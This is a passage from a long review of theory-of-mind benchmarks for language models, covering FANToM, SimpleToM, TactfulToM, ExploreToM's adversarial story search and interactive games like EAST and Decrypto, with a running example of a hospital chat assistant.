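This is a large improvement, although GPT-4's 12.3%, scored when it answered directly, is a low starting point. GPT-4 scored 26.6% when Kim and colleagues told it to think step by step, and Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model that they had trained on other FANToM conversations, scored 53.7%. GPT-4's score also varied between versions, with the October 2023 version scoring only 4.1% when answering directly. The remaining gap to humans is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 20 points. With so few sets,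 the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 95% for the students and from about 60% to 74% for GPT-5.5.

Frei also changed the grader. Kim and colleagues used fixed rules to read yes-or-no answers, and compared free-text answers with the two options using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Frei used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, because the old rules could misjudge answers. The All score leaves out free text, where the two methods would differ most, so the new grader is unlikely to explain much of the rise. But a few misread lists would change a strict score, so a precise comparison would require both graders to mark the same answers.

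The newer models sometimes credited characters with knowledge they lacked and sometimes overlooked knowledge they had. Before Nathaniel arrives in one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard the story. In another conversation, GPT-5.5 left a character who had heard the relevant remarks off its list because nobody had said outright that he understood them. The 2023 models mostly listed too many names, whereas Frei found a fairly persistent tendency to list too few.

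At least one "mistake" looks like an error in the answer key. Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The key's answer is no, since Nina was absent when he described it. The model answered yes, because Collin seems to have mistaken Nina for Elena. On the text alone, the model's answer seems better because it takes Collin's false belief into account.

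The way FANToM was made may explain the confusion. When Kim and colleagues had a language model add a character to a conversation, they told it that this person was coming back. In a sample conversation in their paper, a man called Alec says he is back although he has not spoken before.

A commenter on Frei's results raised a wider objection based on the Nina item. The answer key assumes one correct account of who is present and what they heard, but a model may be using a different, equally reasonable account, so a "wrong" answer may not mean it failed to track beliefs. Frei agreed and suggested that benchmarks should also examine the reasoning behind an answer. That would help find faulty items, though a model's stated reasoning may not be how it reached the answer. A simpler remedy is to have several people answer every item and drop those they disagree on. Frei did not count the faulty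 items, but if they made up 5% of the sets, a perfect reader could score no more than 95%.

Later models were scored under different rules, so their results can't be added to this comparison. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,805 FANToM questions with two options each and scored every question separately. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 72.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 61.8%. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, scored 77.6%, so I doubt that the set-up, in which models returned only an option's label, showed the newer models at their best. *ABACUS* (2026) used its own joint score. It paired questions about the same person, with one pair each on information access, answerability and belief, and required all six answers to be correct. The reasoning version of the Chinese model Kimi got all six right 35% of the time. It got both answers right for 50% of the pairs on information access, 52%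 on answerability and 70% on belief. If its errors on the three pairs were independent, it would have got all six right only 18% of the time, so its errors overlapped a good deal too.

### Forty-six kinds of task

FANToM tests whether a model can track who heard what. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) aimed for more breadth in *CogToM*. They adapted tasks from psychology and added their own, for a total of 46 kinds of task and 8,513 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English. GPT-5.1 expanded the researchers' examples into a larger set, and pairs of graduate students answered the items independently. The researchers put each question to 22 models five times, changing the order of the options so that a habit of picking "A" would not raise a model's score.

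The Llama 2 models of 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. GPT-5.1's score calls for some caution because the model helped write the items, and the researchers revised or dropped those on which it disagreed with the students. Chung and colleagues later measured 81.5% for GPT-5.6-Luna on a subset of 2,154 English questions.

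Most models scored between 80% and 95% on emotions, desires and non-literal language. They did worst on perception, which includes working out what a scene looks like from where someone else is standing. The median there was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models had to answer with a single letter and no working, a severe handicap on spatial puzzles, so the score reflects their quick answers more than what they could do with time to reason.

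Accuracy on second-order false beliefs was about 15% lower than on first-order ones. Category averages also hid large differences between tasks. In the desires category, models averaged about 95% on a task about people who want different things but only about 60% on the Yummy-yucky Task. That task comes from an experiment in which toddlers had to offer an adult the food the adult liked, even if they disliked it themselves. On the older kinds of task, average accuracy was 90% to 100% for most questions, leaving little room to tell good models apart. The hospital would therefore learn very little from a supplier's high score on those tasks.

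### Using a belief to predict behaviour

Knowing what someone believes is useful mainly for predicting what they will do. The stories in SimpleToM have two sentences. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in the supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the crisps inside are mouldy. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould and whether she will pay for the crisps or report them. It is then told that she paid and asked whether that was reasonable.

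| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

These results date from 2024 and 2025. Guessing would score 50% on each question, so GPT-4o's 15.3% shows a consistent error. It seems to have judged Mary by what the reader knows about the crisps. The word "reasonable" may be part of the problem, since buying mouldy food is a bad idea whether or not the buyer knows about the mould. But that wording can't explain the errors about what she will do next, and Gu and colleagues found people more consistent across the three questions.

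Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score on behaviour only to 62.8%. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox and her neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o's lengthy reasoning concluded that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, without addressing whether the neighbour knew about it. Reminding the models, by including their own answers about what the character knew in the prompt, worked much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgment, and GPT-4o rose to 82.8% and 42.2%. Claude evidently could make the inference but did not do so without the reminder.

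Newer models still have this problem. Chung and colleagues gave 891 SimpleToM questions to GPT-5.6-Luna, which scored 49.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 67.0%. The doubts about their label-only set-up apply here too, and these totals can't show which of the three questions caused the errors. Predicting Mary's behaviour is also still literal theory of mind, because the model only answers questions about her. An evaluator needs an interactive test to find out whether the model would act on its prediction.

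### White lies

People in a hospital chat sometimes lie to each other, and a model that takes every statement at face value will misunderstand them. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) is a test of white lies with 100 conversations and about 6,700 questions. It breaks each lie into the truth, the false statement and the real reason for telling it, and gives the characters different parts of this information.

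Suppose a nurse has thrown away Ruth's wilted flowers. To spare Ruth's feelings, Miriam tells her that their mother still has the flowers by her bed. Miriam is the liar, and Daniel, who knows the whole story, is an accomplice. The nurse is an observer who knows the truth but not the lie, and Ruth is the target, who has heard only the lie. The model answers questions about who knows what, whether Miriam's statement is true and why she made it. For harder questions, it has to identify which characters were in a position to tell the lie and which could detect it.

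The researchers also vary how easy the lie is to spot. In the easiest version, the conversation contains a fact that contradicts the lie. In the next, it contains a fact that makes the lie doubtful without disproving it. In the hardest, the truth never comes up, so the model has to infer the lie from the speaker's motive. This keeps a model from passing just by noticing that two statements clash.

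Liu and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025, and all did substantially worse than people. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models did best, and reasoning before answering helped some models and hurt others. The models could often track who knew what but failed to identify why the speaker had lied. GPT-4o also wrote the test conversations, though the researchers supplied the plots and had it write each part separately to reduce the effect of its own understanding of white lies on the text. The motive matters a great deal for Nell because if it mistakes Miriam's remark for an error and corrects it in front of Ruth, it will hurt Ruth even though the correction is accurate.

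### What lies behind a right answer

A model can answer a question correctly and still be wrong about the beliefs that make the answer correct. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box, but also answer that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. The second answer is wrong because Bob did not see her move the ball.

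Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, therefore have models write out the beliefs themselves. In the first stage, a model reads a story and lists its facts, each character's beliefs, and their beliefs about one another's beliefs. In the second, it receives a list of such statements and labels each in seven ways, including whether it is true, who has access to it and how the character came to believe it. The benchmark has 895 stories and 22,343 labelled statements. The score for the first stage combines precision P, the share of the model's statements that match the reference list, with recall R, the share of the reference list that the model found:

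F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.63%. Models were better at listing facts than at assigning beliefs to particular people. In the second stage, their overall labelling accuracy reached 86%, but they were only 56% to 75% accurate on whether knowledge was private, shared or public. Models that did well at this task did not reliably do well at ordinary questions. Gemma 3 27B ranked second at listing beliefs but last of nine models at answering questions about the same stories. Bawatneh and colleagues also found cases where a model answered every question about a story correctly but said a character knew about an event that happened in their absence.

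The absolute scores depend heavily on the models used for marking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and on 21 stories for which people had also written lists, it scored only 72.88% against theirs. GPT-5 decided which statements matched. Replacing it with Llama 3.3 70B raised scores by 14 to 19 points but hardly changed the ranking. OmniToM is therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how much of a story's beliefs a model has recovered.

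Models may also get these answers right by a process that is not specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, to find which components produced its answers to false-belief stories. One group of components tracked whether a representation no longer matched the current state of the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. This process appears to be largely general, applying to out-of-date photographs as well as out-of-date beliefs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has some processing specific to beliefs.

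An evaluator can add another control for this by including in the story a printed notice by the lift that still gives the operation as Thursday, then asking what the notice shows as well as the question about Ruth. If the model does equally well on notices and people over many stories, its score is evidence that it can keep track of outdated information. That skill is enough to catch Ruth's mistake about the date, but it is narrower than the term "theory of mind" suggests.

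## Altering stories to find failures

A model that always names the place where the object started will pass every standard false-belief story. The Sally-Anne story and its many variants are common in the psychology literature, so a model may well have learned that rule in training. An evaluator can catch this by changing the story so that it looks much the same but the character now knows where the object is.

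Suppose that Ruth misses Nell's post in the hospital chat, but Nell has also pinned the new date to the top of the screen, where everyone sees it when they open the chat. Ruth now almost certainly knows that the operation is on Friday. A model that follows the rule will still conclude that she has the wrong date because she was away when it changed, and will correct her unnecessarily.

### Popcorn in a transparent bag

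Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made changes of this kind to the stories behind Kosinski's claim. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the continuation of "She believes that the bag is full of". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the probability fell only to 95%. It was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend had told her about the popcorn and she believed the friend, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

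The result depended on the exact prompt. When the transparent-bag story ended with "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 preferred "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported the opposite, then traced the difference to an accidental double space in the prompt. Since a stray space can reverse the answer, neither a right nor a wrong answer is good evidence that the model has a settled view about Sam's beliefs.

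Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised its answers, and a score of 99% would hide that. This is a good argument against claims that a model has learned a general method. It matters less to the hospital, which mainly needs to know how often Nell will be wrong in real chats.

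*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) turned the alterations into a test of 183 questions. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about a moved object, but 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on a container instead of in it. An older GPT-3 model scored 66.7% and 71.4% on the same two alterations. The older model did not necessarily understand more, though. In both alterations the character can see where the object is, so a model that ignores beliefs and always names the real location will answer correctly.

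Shapira and colleagues suggest some causes of these errors that have little to do with reasoning about minds. People rarely write down what is obvious, so when a text mentions a false label, somebody in it usually believes the label. Training to follow instructions may also lead a model to treat every detail in a question as important. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container stories a little at a time and found that models often failed to make the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Later work described by Keller and Eisenmann found that spelling out such implications removes many of the errors. A model that fails for this reason may reason well about beliefs when given what the character saw, but it would still be wrong about Ruth and the pinned message.

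### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, which they ran with thinking on and off. They wrote a new story for each of Ullman's alterations to avoid using stories the models had seen in training. To get full marks, a model had to give both a correct answer and a correct explanation.

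Claude got full marks on five of the seven reported alterations with thinking on, but only 70% of the marks on those five with thinking off. It got full marks on the standard Sally-Anne stories either way, so thinking helped when the story was misleading.

One exchange suggests how thinking helps. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes a label for it, and then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer because Jake had just put the toys in. De Haan and colleagues infer that the model already had the necessary skill but applied it inconsistently. They connect this with earlier research in which reasoning training made models solve problems more often, but only problems they could already solve sometimes.

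The two remaining alterations were transparent containers and objects placed on containers. Every model scored zero on both except GPT-5, which got half marks for the transparent ones. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The expected answer is the suitcase, where the flower is in plain view. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models fail because they can't picture the scene, but Claude's words fit a simpler explanation, that it recognised a familiar plot. "Chest" is also a defensible answer to where Adu will look first, because the new story doesn't say that Adu looks around the room before the question, as the man does in Ullman's version. De Haan and colleagues did not test the stories on people.

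I think these results only slightly favour steadier general reasoning over better social reasoning, because there was only one new story per alteration and Claude with thinking off is not the same as the model before its reasoning training. De Haan and colleagues propose comparing reasoning models with the same models before reasoning training, giving each many tries at a question and counting a success if any try is right. On a question with two possible answers, random guessing would be right at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time. The comparison would therefore show very little unless the explanations were graded too.

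Some benchmark scores they reproduce from another study suggest that reasoning can also replace one bias with another. On a reworded version of ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories in the style of Sally-Anne, GPT-4o got 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief ones right. The reasoning model o1-preview got 100% and 36%. We would expect scores like that from a model that assumes every such story contains a mistaken character. Its average was higher, 68% against 59.5%, but a model that makes this assumption would correct Ruth even when she was right.

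Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three benchmarks. Reasoning models did better on one, worse on another in every pairing, and had mixed results on Hi-ToM, where beliefs are nested up to the fourth order. On Hi-ToM, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms performance on hard social questions, but their limit on output length may have contributed to the effect. They capped most outputs at 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM were concentrated at that length, so some of its answers may have been cut off. When the researchers stopped a small Qwen model's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1%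 to 70.6%. The gain could have come from less deliberation or from fewer unfinished answers.

### How ExploreToM searches for hard stories

Ullman and Shapira's team wrote their alterations by hand. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories a particular model gets wrong.

A language model first supplies a setting, with names, rooms, objects and topics of conversation. Ordinary code then builds the plot from a list of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object, changing its state, or telling somebody something in private. Each action has conditions (a character can't enter a room they are already in) and updates both the facts and what every character believes. Programmers have to write these updates by hand, which keeps the list short, but one rule can cover many events. Peeling an apple and covering it in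 chocolate both change how it looks, so they affect beliefs in the same way. Poisoning the apple needs a different rule because someone who walks in later won't notice.

| Step in the story | What the program records |
|---|---|
| Anne and Beth enter the kitchen | Each knows that the other is there |
| Anne leaves | Beth knows that Anne has gone |
| Beth salts the apple | Beth knows that it is salted and Anne does not |
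| Diane watches in secret | Diane knows that it is salted, but Beth does not think that Diane knows |

The last step uses ExploreToM's secret and distracted witnesses, which earlier story generators lacked. In their stories, everyone who saw an event also knew who else had seen it. A secret witness sees an event without the others knowing, for example through a security camera, and a distracted witness misses an event without the others noticing. Miriam would be a distracted witness if she was in the hospital group but hadn't looked at her phone.

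The program generates questions and answers from these records without a language model. The questions can be first-order ("Does Diane know that the apple is salted?"), second-order ("Does Beth think that Diane knows?") or only about the facts, now or earlier in the story. A person who checked 100 questions agreed with 99% of the program's answers. Sclar and colleagues call a question interesting if its answer depends on which character it is about. Such questions are rare in randomly assembled stories. At least 78% of random stories that used only ToMi's actions had none.

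The program therefore searches. It adds three actions at a time, up to fifteen in all, and gives each partial story s a score:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the target's accuracy on the questions about the story so far. The other term, h(s), estimates how hard it will be to finish the story in the way the evaluator wants, for example with three people and two rooms. To calculate it, the program tries 50 random continuations:

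h(s) = 0.1 × (1 − the share of continuations that meet the requirements)

The program extends the partial story with the lowest f. Suppose the target gets 40% of the questions right on one partial story, and 25 of its 50 continuations meet the requirements. Then f is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. If the target gets 42% right on another story and all 50 continuations meet the requirements, f is 0.42, so the program extends that story first.

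This method adapts A* search, which people normally use to find the shortest route. In route-finding, g is the distance covered so far and never goes down, whereas a model's accuracy can go up or down as a story grows. ExploreToM also examines only 50 partial stories for each one it completes. For both reasons, it finds hard stories but can't guarantee the hardest. Sclar and colleagues compared the search with generating many stories on the same budget and keeping those that Llama-3.1-70B did worst on. The A* stories were harder by only two percentage points, though they were also shorter.

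A language model can then rewrite the plot as natural prose. This raised average accuracy by 12 points, partly because the prose sometimes made the characters' beliefs more explicit. It also lowered the human checker's agreement with the answers to 89%. Sclar and colleagues therefore tested models on the bare plots and used the prose only for training.

### What a low score shows

The best-known results from ExploreToM are accuracies as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Each is that model's worst result across 18 groups of 90 stories, which the program had chosen because the model did badly on them. GPT-4o scored 9% on stories in which objects move between containers and rooms, where Llama scored 11%. Llama scored 0% on stories with secret and distracted witnesses, where GPT-4o scored 25%. In a random sample from all the stories found against each model, which included second-order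 questions that the search had not targeted, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%.

Adversarial selection, which means choosing test items because the target fails them, lowers a score even when the chosen items are no harder than the rest. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and an evaluator gives it 100 equally hard stories with ten questions each. If its errors fall at random, the results will look roughly like this:

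| Right answers out of ten | Number of stories |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35 |
| 9 | 39 |
| 8 | 19 |
| 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 |

The ten lowest-scoring stories are the one with six right answers, the six with seven, and three of those with eight. Together they have 72 right answers out of 100, so an evaluator who kept only these stories would report 72% for a model whose true accuracy is 90%. Asking ten fresh questions about each of these stories would bring the score back to about 90%. If it stayed near 72% instead, the stories really would be harder for this model.

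The score also depends on how many stories the evaluator searches. If the evaluator kept the worst ten stories out of 1,000 instead of 100, the same model would score just under 60%. Two equally good models can therefore get very different scores if the evaluator searches longer for failures in one of them. An auditor model that pushes hardest where the target has started to waver also selects for failures in this way.

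An adversarial score shows that failures exist, and the stories behind it can show what kind they are, but it doesn't show how common they are. The hospital could estimate that from a random sample of its chats. If distracted witnesses mattered in 2% of chats, and Nell got 80% of those wrong, the failure would affect 1.6% of all chats. An adversarial score also doesn't show which of two separately attacked models is better, because each was tested on stories chosen for its own weaknesses. A fair comparison would test both on the same stories, preferably ones found by attacking a third model. In Sclar and colleagues' data, GPT-4o scored 74% and Llama 68% on stories found by attacking Mixtral.

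Many of the failures in ExploreToM are not specific to beliefs. GPT-4o got 58% of the interesting questions right but only 37% of the others, to which every character would give the same answer. It often lost track of what had happened. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), which generates its stories from a set plan, found belief questions harder than questions about the state of the world, even for some newer models. ExploreToM's search may have found so many ordinary tracking failures because tracking errors also cause wrong answers about beliefs, which the search targets.

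Two studies give scores for later models, but neither searched for failures of the models it was testing. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 67% and DeepSeek-V3 65% on 1,066 ExploreToM questions. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 passed just under 80% of new false-belief items built on the same framework. This score is stricter than Lu's because an item counted only if every answer was right. A new search against GPT-5 might well find groups of stories on which it scores very low.

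### Training on the generated stories

Ullman had deliberately not supplied a generator of altered stories. He worried that models would be trained on its output and pass the tests, and that it would still be unclear what they had learned. ExploreToM is such a generator, and Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 examples from it.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
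| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The 27-point gain on ToMi is large, but ToMi's stories use only three of the actions in ExploreToM's language, so the model had trained on very similar material. A much newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 70.9% on 254 ToMi questions in the label-only test by Chung and colleagues. Even allowing for that set-up, a small model from 2024 is unlikely to understand people better than GPT-5.6-Luna does. Sclar and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on FANToM to length, because its conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens and their training examples stopped at 300. That may be right, but the gain still did not carry over to realistic conversations.

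Lu and colleagues give a further reason for doubt. After training on 3,200 examples, even models with half a billion parameters, small by current standards, got about 90% or more of the ExploreToM questions right. As one small model's accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%, its responses became 88% shorter and contained hardly any reasoning about who believed what. The model might still have tracked beliefs internally, but a learned rule would produce the same scores. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) trained a small model on combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, tested it on other tasks, and concluded that it had not learned a theory of mind that generalizes.

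*OSCToM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the A* search with a story generator that learns from rewards. Six small models, trained to imitate a larger model's ratings, estimate how hard each story is. This is much faster than questioning a target model about every story, but it selects stories that are rated difficult, whether or not a given target fails them. Srishty and colleagues report that the model they trained on the resulting stories scored 76% on FANToM, against 0.2% for Sclar's. These figures almost certainly use different scoring rules. In Chung's test, which scored each question separately, Llama-3.1-8B answered 58.8% of FANToM questions correctly without this training.

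### The same problem with different details

Another way to look for learned patterns is to keep the logic of a problem and change everything else. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) does this with two small worlds. In ContainerWorld, Jason stands beside a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The model is told which fruit Jason likes and what he believes is in each container, and predicts which one he will open. In MovieWorld, Jason chooses between a film that starts in five minutes and one that starts in ninety, and each film is action, romance or both. Every problem in one world has a counterpart in the other.

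GPT-4o looked competent in each world taken separately. Its predictions agreed better with a full model of human choice, which combines beliefs, desires and costs, than with versions that left something out. But its predictions in the two worlds had a correlation of only 0.48. Muchovej and colleagues also gave GPT-4o Jason's action and asked what he must believe or want. Its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well across the worlds (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly did (0.18).

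They then tested whether GPT-4o's inferences and predictions were consistent within a single world. If it infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he thinks the box holds only oranges, which he dislikes, it should also predict that a man with that belief would walk to the basket. GPT-4o was not reliably consistent in either world.

The two worlds are not fully equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a box of mixed fruit, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action-romance, and might sensibly wait for a pure action film. Of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, the distant choice is right in four in ContainerWorld, while a consistent reader who avoided mixed films would choose the later film in six. That difference alone would lower the correlation between the worlds to roughly 0.8, which explains some of the shortfall, but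 the correlation of 0.48 is still well below 0.8.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o does not have a theory of mind. This follows from their definition, which requires a single causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. The model must work for both fruit and films, and it must both predict behaviour from mental states and infer mental states from behaviour. Premack and Woodruff's definition is looser and allows a creature to have a theory of mind even if it attributes mental states badly, so the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The study's human standard is also a set of rules for rational choice. The problems were not given to people, who might not be perfectly consistent either. GPT-4o's inconsistency is good evidence against one general theory behind all its answers, but weaker evidence against a collection of narrower abilities, some of which, such as inferring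 beliefs, transferred fairly well.

The study tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and predicts similar results for other models. That prediction needs checking, because in a false-belief experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4o's answers were erratic while GPT-5's were nearly perfect in every condition. That experiment did not test whether predictions carry over from one world to another, so GPT-5 could still fail Muchovej's test. An evaluator testing Nell could change the ward instead of the date and compare the errors. If Nell notices that Ruth has the wrong date but not that she is heading for the wrong ward, the hospital can't use Nell's score on dates to predict how it will handle other changes.

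## Testing social reasoning in games and joint tasks

Stories can show whether Nell recognises that Ruth has the wrong date, but not whether Nell will do anything about it. To find that out, an evaluator has to let the model act, as in games and joint tasks where the results depend on how well it has understood someone else. But these also require planning, memory and a competent partner, so a model can do badly for reasons that have little to do with understanding people.

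### Predicting a move and responding to it

The main argument for interactive tests comes from Riemer and colleagues, who proposed the distinction between literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) and functional theory of mind (acting on those predictions). They argue that most benchmarks measure only the literal kind. Testing the literal kind is usually enough for people, because they act on their predictions about others. But language models often give inconsistent answers, so an evaluator can't assume that a model that predicts someone's behaviour will also use the prediction.

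Their simplest example is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. If the partner always plays rock, a good player soon settles on paper. Riemer and colleagues measured each model's regret, which is the reward it lost by not playing as well as possible:

regret = Σₜ (rₜ* − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the model's reward in round t and rₜ* is the reward for the best response. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play has an average regret of 1 point per round. Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of its partner's moves. Acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.05 points per round, but its actual regret was 0.97, about the same as for random play. A simple program that learned from the results of earlier rounds had a regret of 0.08.

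Random play makes sense against a clever opponent because it leaves no pattern to exploit, but it misses the chance to beat someone who always plays rock. However, this opponent has no beliefs or desires, and predicting another rock only requires noticing the repetition. The experiment is good evidence of what *Agentic Large Language Models* (Plaat et al.) calls the "knowing-doing gap", but weaker evidence about how models use what they infer about minds.

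Part of the gap also has causes unrelated to other players. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B its partner's next move, its regret was still 0.24. Telling it to maximise its reward reduced this to 0.15, and leaving out the payoff table too reduced it to 0.10. The model no longer had to predict anything, so Riemer and colleagues suspect that it had trouble reasoning over a long record of past rounds. An evaluator could run a similar check on Nell by telling it that Ruth believes the operation is on Thursday. If Nell still doesn't correct her, its difficulty isn't in working out what Ruth believes.

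A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the opposite problem. It responded well to its partner, with a regret of only 0.07, but predicted just 63.7% of the partner's moves. Acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.54. Against a slightly more complicated partner, which copied the model's previous move, its regret rose to 0.91.

### Choosing the same word

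*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of long records by using a one-move game. In its Epistemic (A)symmetry Schelling Task (EAST), two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. The copies can't communicate, and they win only if they choose the same word. A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without communicating because it stands out to all of them.

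In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose among "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The prompts tell both players who knows whose profession.

| Who knows the other's profession? | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Stitches | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | Both players know that one of them is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know that the other is a tailor |
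| Neither player | Bicycle | Neither can expect the other to think of their profession, and this word belongs to neither |

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten such scenarios. Each model played 90 games, covering every scenario under all three conditions with each of three prompts, which told it to answer at once, to think step by step, or to think about what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched on the expected word almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most other models did so in only 20–30% of games when only one player knew. When neither knew, most models succeeded in 10–30% of games if told to think about what the other player knew, and hardly ever with the other prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without that prompt.

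Two players choosing at random would both pick "scalpel" only 6% of the time, but a 20–30% success rate could still arise without either player reasoning about the other. The surgeon can choose "scalpel" simply because it is a surgeon's word, and if it always does, a tailor choosing at random will match it 25% of the time. The failures did seem to come mostly from the player in the tailor's position. In one case, the tailor reasoned that "the surgeon knows I'm a tailor", although the prompt had said the opposite, and chose "fabric". In many other failed games, the models correctly tracked what both players knew but still chose different words.

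The expected word is easiest to defend when only the tailor knows, because choosing "scalpel" relies on information that both players have. When neither knows, the expected word is "bicycle", and the case for it is weaker. The players don't know how the researchers built the list, and anyone can see from the words alone that "stitches" goes with both "fabric" and "scalpel". "Stitches" stands out as the link between those two words, and "bicycle" as the odd one out. "Bicycle" would also be a reasonable choice when both players know everything. The prompt promises a win for any match, so any word is a good choice if the other player will choose it too, but Rocca and colleagues label matches on any word but the expected one "accidental". The choices of human pairs would be a better standard, and the researchers plan to test this.

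The scenarios are also few and uneven. Two of the ten pair a tailor with a surgeon and use almost the same words. In another, a maths teacher who doesn't know that the other player is a marine biologist should choose "algebra", but "school" is also on the list and seems just as natural. Each condition has only ten games per prompt, so a model that won all ten could still have a true success rate as low as 74%.

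Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it, since the expected answers probably follow its own word associations. It was also the only frontier model tested, so the finding that only frontier models succeed is based on one model. I think EAST is stronger evidence that small models lose track of who knows what than that Gemini has solved this problem.

### Decrypto

EAST pairs each model with a copy of itself, which may share its associations. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game that models can also play with people. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". On each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits, say 2-3-4, and gives a hint for each, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an opponent, Eve, who can't see the keywords,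 both guess the code. Everyone then learns the code, so Eve gradually collects hints for each digit. If the hints for 3 have been "lightning" and "Zeus", she can expect a third to relate to storms.

Eve wins if she guesses two codes or Bob gets two wrong, and Alice and Bob win if neither happens within eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints that are clear to Bob, who knows the keywords, but obscure to Eve, who has seen only the earlier hints.

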